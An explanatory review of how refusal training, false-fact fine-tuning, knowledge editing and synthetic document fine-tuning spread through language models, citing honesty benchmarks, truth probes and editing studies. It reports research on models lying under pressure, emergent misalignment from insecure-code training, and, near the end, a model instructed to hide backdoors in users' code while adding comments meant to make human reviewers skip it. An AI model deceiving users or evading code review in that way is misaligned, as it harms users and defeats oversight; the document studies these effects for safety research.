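# How refusal training and trained falsehood generalize in language models

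## What is being compared

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It acquires most of its knowledge in a first stage of training, on books, web pages and code. Its developers then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with the answers they want. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from giving a true answer it would otherwise give. Developers do this to keep dangerous instructions or private details out of its replies, and researchers do it to study how models take up false claims. The effects often extend beyond the questions in the training data. A model that learns one wrong birthplace may make mistakes about a region, and a model that learns many wrong answers may misbehave on unrelated matters. It is much less clear whether training a model to refuse affects as wide a range of its other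 behaviour as training it to state falsehoods, or the same kinds of behaviour.

### One question, four targets

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" to contrast a model that answers "Berlin" with one that answers "I don't know". Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century German historian, was born in Rantzau, in Schleswig-Holstein. The paper is about unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact, but the example also applies to the other ways of keeping "Rantzau" out of a reply. The methods differ in their target, the text that the model learns to produce.

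| Intervention | Training target | What the target asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | "I won't answer questions about this person." | Nothing about Wattenbach, and nothing about what the model knows |
| Statement of ignorance | "I don't know where he was born." | That the model lacks the answer |
| Knowledge editing (a small, targeted change to one stored fact) | "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin." | A false birthplace |
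| Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) | Many invented texts, such as an encyclopedia entry, an obituary and a guide to historians' houses, that all treat his Berlin birth as settled | A false birthplace, with a world around it in which it is true |

Fine-tuning treats all four alike. The standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) as the negative log-likelihood of the target. For a single example it is

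$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the question, s₁ to s_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target, and θ stands for the model's weights. For an invented document there need be no question, and the sum runs over the document's own text. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of each target token given the ones before it. The formula has no term for truth, and none that marks a reply as a refusal. (Some unlearning methods work the other way and push the probability of the true answer down.)

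Many different changes inside a model would make "Berlin" more probable after that question. The model could store a new fact about one historian, confuse the birthplaces of German scholars in general, answer every question about birthplaces wrongly, or act as an assistant that misinforms people. The example fits all of these changes, and training produces some mix of them. So if two sets of training data differ only in the content of the answers, any difference in how far the effects spread must come from that mix or, more loosely, from what the model infers from the target.

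Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe this inference in terms of character. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of speaker, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict what an example will teach, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Perhaps their most telling evidence comes from models trained to give insecure code to users who did not ask for it. These models can misbehave far outside programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The broad misconduct does not appear when the trainers add an explicit request for insecure code to the prompt, which changes what the code implies about the speaker but not the code itself. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and it offers no way to calculate how large an effect will be.

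### False answers and false refusals

"Berlin" is the wrong birthplace for Wattenbach, but a model trained to give that answer may or may not believe it. Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently gives it as an answer, reasons from it and represents it internally as true. This definition implies nothing about experience. If the model never learned where Wattenbach was born, the trained answer contradicts none of its beliefs. If it did, training may replace Rantzau with Berlin throughout, so that the model also reasons about a Berlin childhood. Training may instead change only the reply, so that the model says Berlin while still representing Rantzau as his birthplace. Only in this last case does the model practice contradicting its own beliefs.

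Similarly, "I don't know" is true if the model lacks the knowledge. If the model still stores "Rantzau", the statement is false, though the falsehood is about the model and not about Wattenbach. A refusal that misstates its reason is also a falsehood about the model, such as "I have no access to biographical records" from a model whose developers simply want the answer withheld. A bare "I won't answer that" is less likely to be false, since it states a policy that the training puts in place. Some refusals are therefore also falsehoods, so the comparison can't treat the two as separate categories.

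Marks and colleagues apply this to a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) confidential. The developer could train the model to deny knowing of any such prompt, or to reply that it cannot share the contents. Both responses keep the secret, but the denial is untrue, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie. They infer this from their theory and do not test it with an experiment.

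Telling the two kinds of "I don't know" apart requires an estimate of what the model knows. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang, Chern and colleagues, samples several answers to each question from the model before training and counts the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. It then compares replies before and after training with two scores. The prudence score is the share of "I don't know" replies after training among questions the model failed to answer correctly both before and after. The over-conservativeness score is the share of "I don't know" replies after training among questions the model answered correctly before. This score is roughly a rate of false "I don't know", though the model may have lost some of the knowledge during training.

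Sun and colleagues address that reservation by asking the question again in another form. If a model responds that it doesn't know Wattenbach's birthplace but picks Rantzau from a list of towns, the knowledge was still there. The wording of a reply can also be ambiguous. The stock reply in Yang and colleagues' training data is "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question", which on its own could equally be a policy refusal. Only the accompanying prompt makes the meaning clear, by reserving the reply for cases where the model does not know the answer.

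### Honesty against accuracy

A model is accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. Wattenbach, for example, was born in Rantzau. A model that believes he was born in Berlin and says so is honest but inaccurate, while a model that believes he was born in Rantzau but answers "Berlin" is accurate but dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) is built around this distinction and defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to take it as true.

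Each of the 1,500 items in the test has a proposition with a known answer, a set of neutral questions, and a "pressure prompt", which sets up a realistic situation that rewards a false statement. The neutral questions elicit the model's belief. The testers ask the main question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and record no belief if the answers conflict. The pressure prompt elicits a statement on the same proposition. For Wattenbach, it might be a request to write a speech for a Berlin society that wants to claim him as a native son. A second language model extracts the position taken in each reply. The testers then measure honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the known answer.

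In 2025, the models tested lied on between 27% of items (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). These scores are now only of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models. A more useful finding is that, across 27 models of different sizes, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60), so a test of factual knowledge evidently can't replace a test of honesty.

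Two features of the test's design matter when training has altered a model's answers. First, Ren and colleagues do not count evasion as a lie, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model that declined to answer every question would therefore score perfectly, and a false "I don't know" would probably not count as a lie either, because it takes no position on the proposition. Second, the test treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and fine-tuning on "Berlin" changes that answer. A model that has learned to answer "Berlin" consistently will count as believing it, whether or not it still stores "Rantzau" internally. This is the main reason researchers also look inside the model.

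### What a truth probe can and cannot show

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed Llama 2 models plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and recorded the activations at the closing full stop in a middle layer. They averaged the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and those of the false ones (μ⁻) and took the difference as the truth direction:

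$$d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(d^{\top} h)$$

A new sentence gets a high score if its activations, h, lie far along d, and the logistic function σ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1.

Such a direction seems to capture more than the phrasing of true sentences. Probes that Marks and Tegmark built from comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a baseline that uses only the wording of the sentences. On this transfer the baseline scores 0.49, no better than guessing, against 0.97 for the published probes, so wording does not explain the result. Marks and Tegmark also added d to the activations of false statements, which made a model label them true. In the better conditions, this had over 80% of the effect that a true statement would have had. But they used only simple, uncontroversial statements,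 so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Truth directions are also less universal than the early results suggested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that early-layer probes trained on plain statements almost always rank false negated statements above true ones, a problem that disappears in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes which transfer well between kinds of fact fall to near chance on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because of the examples it was trained on, even if the model has a general representation of truth.

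Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model by reward to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe built on the ally conversations scored 0.006 with the rival. That probe may have tracked the expected answer rather than the true bit, since the two are always the same with the ally, so its low score doesn't show that the true bit had become unreadable. A probe built on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. It had more examples to learn from, and the bit was written in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the truth remained readable but not that the model used it.

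Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) retrains its probes on each fine-tuned model. But refitting a probe can change the result even when the model's weights stay the same. On one prompt variant, Jayabahu found that a refitted probe scored 0.080 and an older, frozen one scored 0.986 on the same trials. It is therefore sensible to report both results, and Sturgeon and colleagues do check their largest shifts against the original probe. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes separated honest from dishonest conditions more easily after fine-tuning on wrong answers, in all five models. That improvement may be a trace of the fine-tuning itself rather than evidence that the models represent honesty more clearly.

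### Where training spreads, and what a fair test needs

Training on the Wattenbach question could change the model's answers about related facts, such as which region he came from or which historians Rantzau produced. It could also weaken the model's internal separation of true and false statements, making them harder to distinguish with a probe even on subjects far from German historians. Finally, it could change the model's general behaviour, including its honesty under pressure and the advice it gives to strangers. These effects need separate measurements because a model could get every related fact wrong and still behave well, or the reverse.

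Attributing any such change to falsehood requires a second model that has had the same training without the falsehood. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Knowingly Wrong*. They instruct a model to answer a fixed set of questions wrongly, screen the answers, delete the instruction, and fine-tune on what remains. The control uses the same questions and procedure with an instruction to answer correctly, and the two sets are the same size. They also measure belief directly, using a truth probe and the probabilities the model gives to true and false options in multiple-choice questions.

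A fair comparison with refusal would add two more sets to this design, one of responses that decline the same questions and one of responses that claim not to know the answers, with the amount of data held equal and only the target answers changed. Even then some imbalance is hard to avoid, because a false answer has to fit its question, whereas "I don't know" fits any question and a model can learn to produce it without attending to what it was asked. The refusals would at least have to vary in wording. The true control mostly teaches the model what it would have answered anyway, so false answers differ from it in being unexpected as well as untrue. A baseline from Yang and colleagues is a useful supplement because it trains on correct answers to questions that the model had been getting wrong, which are both true and unexpected.

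Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave it to future work to train models to deflect or withhold information. Most other experiments also study either refusal or falsehood, but not both, so the two can usually be compared only indirectly, with each measured against its own control.

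## Editing one fact and tracing its consequences

Knowledge editing has the narrowest aim of all the ways to put a falsehood into a model. It is meant to change one fact, such as the historian Wattenbach's birthplace, and nothing else. But other facts depend on that one: if Wattenbach was born in Berlin, he did not come from Holstein, and he belongs on a list of historians born in Berlin. An edit can fail to change these dependent facts, and it can also change facts unrelated to him.

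### How an edit changes the weights

Editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Wilhelm Wattenbach, place of birth, Rantzau). An edit replaces only the object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for the point at which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves the object. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the subject's name, which makes the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at a single layer and token, to see which restoration brought the answer back.

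Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, accounted for much more of this effect than attention, which moves information between tokens.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers work roughly like a lookup table. A layer's input at the end of the name "Wilhelm Wattenbach" is a key, and multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix gives a value that carries what the model has stored about him. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the matrix so that the same key returns a different value. It averages the key over short random texts that end in the subject's name, then searches for a value that makes the model output "Berlin",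 with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Wilhelm Wattenbach is a". It writes the new key-value pair into the matrix in a single algebraic step.

The best-known editors differ mainly in that last step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, express it as one least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lambda_1 \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

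Here Δ is the change to the weights. K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the edited facts, while K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values that the model should keep. The solution is

$$\Delta = \lambda_1 R K_1^{\top}\left(\lambda_1 K_1 K_1^{\top} + \lambda_2 K_0 K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

where R is the gap between the new values and the ones the layer currently returns. As λ₁ goes to infinity, the new fact has to hold exactly, which gives ROME. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, trades the old facts off against the new ones. It can therefore write thousands of facts at once, and it spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) corresponds to the limit in which λ₂ goes to infinity. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix P that removes any component acting on the protected keys,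 so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and each of those keys returns exactly its old value.

The formula has no term for the consequences of the edited fact. The key comes from Wattenbach's name, so the calculation isn't designed to change what the layer returns for "Rantzau" or for "historians born in Berlin". It also doesn't protect every other fact individually, because editors have to estimate K₀ from a sample of general text.

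### One edit, six tests

Early evaluations checked whether an edit took hold, whether it survived rephrasing, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added the facts that an edit implies. They call the resulting changes its ripple effect, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests for them in six ways. Their illustration gives the musician Prince a sibling he never had, Nicholas Carminowe. (A birthplace would not do for all six tests, because a person has only one.)

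| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I (a further fact about the new object) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II (a different subject that leads to the edited one) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
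| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The last row is less obvious than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings share a mother, and under that rule Prince would acquire Carminowe's mother. When an update is false, it has no real consequences to check against, as a true one does, so someone has to decide which other facts should change.

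The benchmark has 4,000 edits drawn from the public database Wikidata, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average. Half are true updates, taken from entries that changed after July 2022, and represent facts too recent for an older model to have learned. The other half are false edits that replace the true object with another of the same type, such as making London the capital of France. The false edits cover 1,000 randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.

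Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to produce the edits) to models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model had already known the relevant facts. Even so, average accuracy over the six tests was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization was much lower, especially for popular subjects. ROME on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, probably because popular subjects have many more facts attached to them.

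One baseline left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME, which edits the weights, by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in its prompt, but not when the same fact was written into its weights.

RippleEdits can't really show whether true edits spread differently from false ones, because its true edits mostly add facts the model never had, while its false edits overwrite facts it may know. The subjects of the two sets of edits also differ in popularity.

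In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in 20.5% of cases, a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%, and text such as "unknown" or "a mystery" in the remaining 45%. The edits trained the model only to state facts, so such training can apparently also make a model express ignorance about related matters.

### Why the ripples are uneven

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in the weights that different facts share. For a fact x, with question qₓ and answer aₓ, the gradient of the answer's probability records how strongly each weight affects it. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts:

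$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

A small step along the gradient of one fact's probability changes another fact's probability approximately in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. The probabilities of facts with similar gradients should therefore change together. In tests of the editing methods ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, GradSim, which measures this similarity, correlated with success on implied facts, with a coefficient as high as 0.85.

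The models' mistakes are perhaps the best evidence for this account. After an edit taught models that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. When asked what language he speaks, an edited model may again answer "Syria", whose gradient was more similar to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradient similarities between Chinese and English were close to zero, and edits made in one language mostly did not carry over to the other.

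Qin and colleagues describe these failures as cases of low similarity, but with negation the similarity is high and the answer changes when it should not. GradSim seems better understood as predicting which answers change with an edit, whether or not logic requires them to. Even this reading has limits, since Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on tests of facts that should stay the same.

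*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) does better on those facts. It compares the activations of two facts, rather than their gradients, at the end of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that matter most for recall. The paper calls overlap between these activations entanglement. Across five editors and three models, entanglement before an edit had a rank correlation of about 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the later disturbance, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. These figures may be somewhat inflated because the test pairs were selected to cover a wide range of disturbances. For Llama 3, a layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper also gives only 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 on the same measure in the main results.

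Entanglement between facts doesn't follow subject matter. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen is strongly entangled with 1,257 others in a collection of 11,427. One cluster joins 1,149 facts about 397 subjects. Baser and colleagues note that their evidence, like that for GradSim, is correlational. Neither study altered the overlap between two facts to test whether the edit's ripple effects also changed.

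### Missing consequences and collateral damage

An edit that does not reach all of a fact's consequences leaves the model with a contradictory world model, meaning the connected body of facts it draws on. The model may generate both the claim that Wattenbach was born in Berlin and the claim that he was a native of Holstein. When the edit is false, incomplete spread has an advantage, because most of what the model generates about him remains true. The belief is then shallow, a finding the next section discusses. If the same edit had spread perfectly, the model would generate more falsehoods, though they would be consistent.

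Collateral damage is different because no chain of reasoning connects it to the edit. If the model now says that other historians were born in Berlin, it has become less accurate without becoming more consistent. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits mostly disturb facts whose internal representations resemble that of the edited fact. Even the best editing method they tried severely disrupted 16.5% of unrelated facts.

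Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems together in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. With five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 63% of implied facts updated correctly, but 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

AlphaEdit did the most damage to nearby facts, at 71%, which is surprising because it is designed to protect knowledge outside the edit. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes AlphaEdit's projection as a theoretical guarantee for that knowledge and reports an average improvement of 36.7% over standard editors. A plausible explanation for the damage is that the guarantee covers only the keys in the protected sample, which may include few of the edited fact's close neighbours.

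Huang and colleagues propose joint neighbourhood optimization, which chooses the new values for an edit and its consequences together. Each value has to produce its intended answer. The method penalizes large changes, most heavily for facts whose keys lie close to a protected key, and it pulls facts with similar keys toward similar values. If the chosen values fail to produce the intended answers, the method cancels the edit. The scores below, in percent, are for 839 false edits to popular subjects on Llama 3.

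| Method | Edit took hold | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Joint neighbourhood optimization | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

These figures aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, which left out failed edits. Every method in the table also received a list of implied facts and edited those. The improvement therefore shows that editing methods have become better at writing several related facts into a model together. It is weaker evidence that a model works out the consequences of one new fact for itself.

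Another approach introduces new facts through stories, which give the model more to reason from. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that this helped on every dataset and with every method it tried. The edited models scored no lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This approach is closer to the invented documents in the next section than to a targeted edit of a single fact.

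### Damage from many edits

A developer who maintains a model by editing would have to make many edits. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 correct facts into GPT-J with each of two methods. MEMIT, which wrote them together, made the model give the new answer 96.7% of the time and barely changed its accuracy on unrelated facts, from 27.0% to 26.6%. With ROME, which wrote them one after another, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. Repeated editing can therefore ruin a model even when every edit is true, so if a model collapses after many false edits, the falsehoods may not be the cause.

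*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT's performance also deteriorates when it edits one fact at a time. As edits accumulated, the model became steadily less accurate on neighbouring facts. It also lost some earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to growth in the weights. ROME and the original MEMIT compute each new edit without accounting for earlier ones, so the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of past edits, which limits the growth to the logarithm of that number. Solving all the edits together keeps the total change below a fixed bound. On Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

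They then derived a one-at-a-time update that matches the batch solution at every step. On Qwen3-8B, its success rate was still 91.3% after 10,000 edits, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But general ability is a poor guide to whether individual facts are intact. On CounterFact, a standard set of false edits, the score for leaving unrelated answers intact was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

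Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, explain more specifically what accumulated edits damage. A model's general abilities depend heavily on the few directions in which each weight matrix stretches its input most. As repeated edits disturb these directions, the model's performance falls. Protecting the directions preserved much of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

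How many edits a model can take before losing its general abilities depends heavily on the test. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), LLaMA models produced random punctuation and scored zero on general knowledge and arithmetic after 100 medical edits with MEMIT, while AlphaEdit preserved most abilities. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) presents a method, MOSE, that keeps general abilities intact through long runs of edits. But when *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on edits written as free text instead of triples, those abilities fell to nearly zero within 500 edits. New editing methods seem to allow more edits without damage mainly when the edits are the kind their developers had in mind.

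Editing can damage a model in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) asked edited models about facts that no edit had touched, and gave them a passage that might contradict what they remembered. The models had to choose between their own answer and the passage's. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a gentle form of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, MMLU accuracy was unchanged to four decimal places, but the model's confidence was a much worse guide to whether it was right. In the quarter of cases where it was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random changes of the same size to the weights had almost no such effect.

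MEMIT did similar harm, and when the models had to answer from retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59% to between 45% and 47%. The model became more stubborn after the LoRA edits and more credulous after MEMIT, so it got worse at telling the situations apart. Anand also found that three of the five model-editor combinations dropped to chance on MMLU while edit success stayed at 100%. The main experiments used false edits from CounterFact and no matched true ones, so they can't show whether the falsehood of the edits contributed to the harm.

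### Honesty and refusal in editing studies

Tests of how a model judges evidence are about as close as editing studies come to measuring honesty. The studies seldom test whether an edited model stays honest under pressure or how it behaves on unrelated questions. A later section covers misconduct after training on a single fact. Most editing studies also lack a comparison model edited to refuse the same questions.

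Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to replace Llama 2's true answers to 40 factual questions with "I don't know". They scored the model by how much its replies overlapped with the true answers. Before editing, the overlap was 0.82. AlphaEdit reduced it to 0.08 on the edited questions and left it at 0.69 on the others. ROME reduced it to 0.01 on the edited questions and 0.04 on the others, so the model had stopped working. ROME breaks down in much the same way after a series of edits that insert correct facts, which suggests that the damage comes more from the accumulation of edits than from their content.

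Refusals have one practical advantage over false answers, in that a single "I don't know" can answer several questions at once. Li and colleagues could therefore join questions in groups of five, which reduced 80 edits to 16. ROME then scored 1.62, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64, on a scale where 2 is perfect and a broken model scores about 1. But the experiment did not try false answers to the same questions or test honesty.

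## Implanting a false belief through invented documents

After an edit to a single fact, a model often fails to infer the consequences. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains the model on the consequences as well as the fact. The trainers describe a world in which the false claim is true, have a language model write thousands of documents from that world, and train on them as if they were ordinary web pages. The documents are not conversations, so whatever the assistant later says about the claim has carried over from documents to dialogue.

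Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out the method for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (SDF). They intended it for safety work, such as replacing dangerous knowledge with errors, or giving a misaligned model false beliefs that lead it to reveal its misalignment. Many of these uses need a belief that survives the model's own reasoning, so most research on SDF concerns how deep the belief goes.

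### How the documents are made

The process starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and consequences, and it answers questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description must specify whether the Earth's year has a different length or something else keeps it the same.

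A language model then extracts a list of key facts from the description. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, turns each kind into several specific ideas, writes several documents per idea, and critiques and revises every draft. Wang and colleagues at first reported that revision substantially strengthened the belief. In June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so revision had been repairing inconsistent documents. With the bug fixed, revision strengthens the belief only modestly.

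*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a more recent version of the pipeline that varies the documents more systematically. The documents come in six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, and three lengths. Some state the claim outright, some elaborate on it, and others take it for granted or mention it in passing. A final editing pass removes hedges and any allusion to the truth.

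Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on many different documents made a claim spread much further into the model's reasoning than training on paraphrases of the universe context. They also began each invented document with a marker tag, excluded from the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these safeguards, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

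Højmark and Scheurer (2026) dropped the tag in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* so that the model would think of the implanted knowledge during their evaluations. How often an implanted claim turns up in unrelated conversation therefore depends partly on the trainers' choices, and comparisons between SDF experiments need to account for this.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each fact, they used LoRA to train the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 web pages. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility.

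| Class | Example | What stands against it in the model |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data end) | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
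| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with two alternatives, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, the editor that shields other facts from the change, they entered every clause of the universe context as a separate edit.

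They first tested generality, which is whether the model uses the false fact when nobody asks about it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature safety in commercial kitchens, and make Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a chain of assumptions), such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A model that had only memorized a sentence about cakes would have little reason to change its estimate.

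Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false world or the true one. SDF and prompting both passed these tests for most facts but did worse on egregious ones. The model trained on inverse cube gravity even changed its estimates of how likely we are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, much as one would expect from the ripple-effect tests. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous responses, so a model that often hedged could look more convinced than it was.

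Beliefs implanted by SDF withstood challenges better than beliefs implanted by prompting. When the researchers told the models that fine-tuning had just taught them something false and asked them to reason from first principles, belief fell only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. The SDF models also mostly held their position through four turns of debate with a model that pointed out contradictions, and they often tried to persuade it by citing details from the invented world.

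Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of these consistently weakened the beliefs either. In one response about cakes, the model acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but settled on 450°F.

Egregious falsehoods were the exception. A model trained on inverse cube gravity applied that law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their strictest test, the model reads descriptions of a world where the implanted claim is true and one where it is false, then chooses which is more likely to be real. Scores fell steadily as the implanted claims became less plausible.

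A model can also act on a claim that it recognizes as false. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", and gave it a system prompt telling it to hide backdoors in users' code. The model sometimes added such comments, yet when shown the true and false versions of the claim side by side, it nearly always identified the false one. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so training on the documents was not necessary in this case. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of the original work, concludes that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. That description seems fair for egregious false claims but less so for plausible ones, where the tests of belief mostly agree.

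### Why some probes are fooled and others are not

Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims, then applied them to pairs made up of an implanted claim and the real fact it contradicted. Except for the most egregiously false claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

Such a probe can only reflect the model's own division between true and false. Once the documents have led the model to treat "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, the probe classifies it as true. But the same probes also classified false claims as true in the prompted models, whose belief weakened markedly under pressure. This result from a standard probe therefore suggests that the model is treating a claim as true in the present context, but is little evidence of how firmly it will hold the claim in another.

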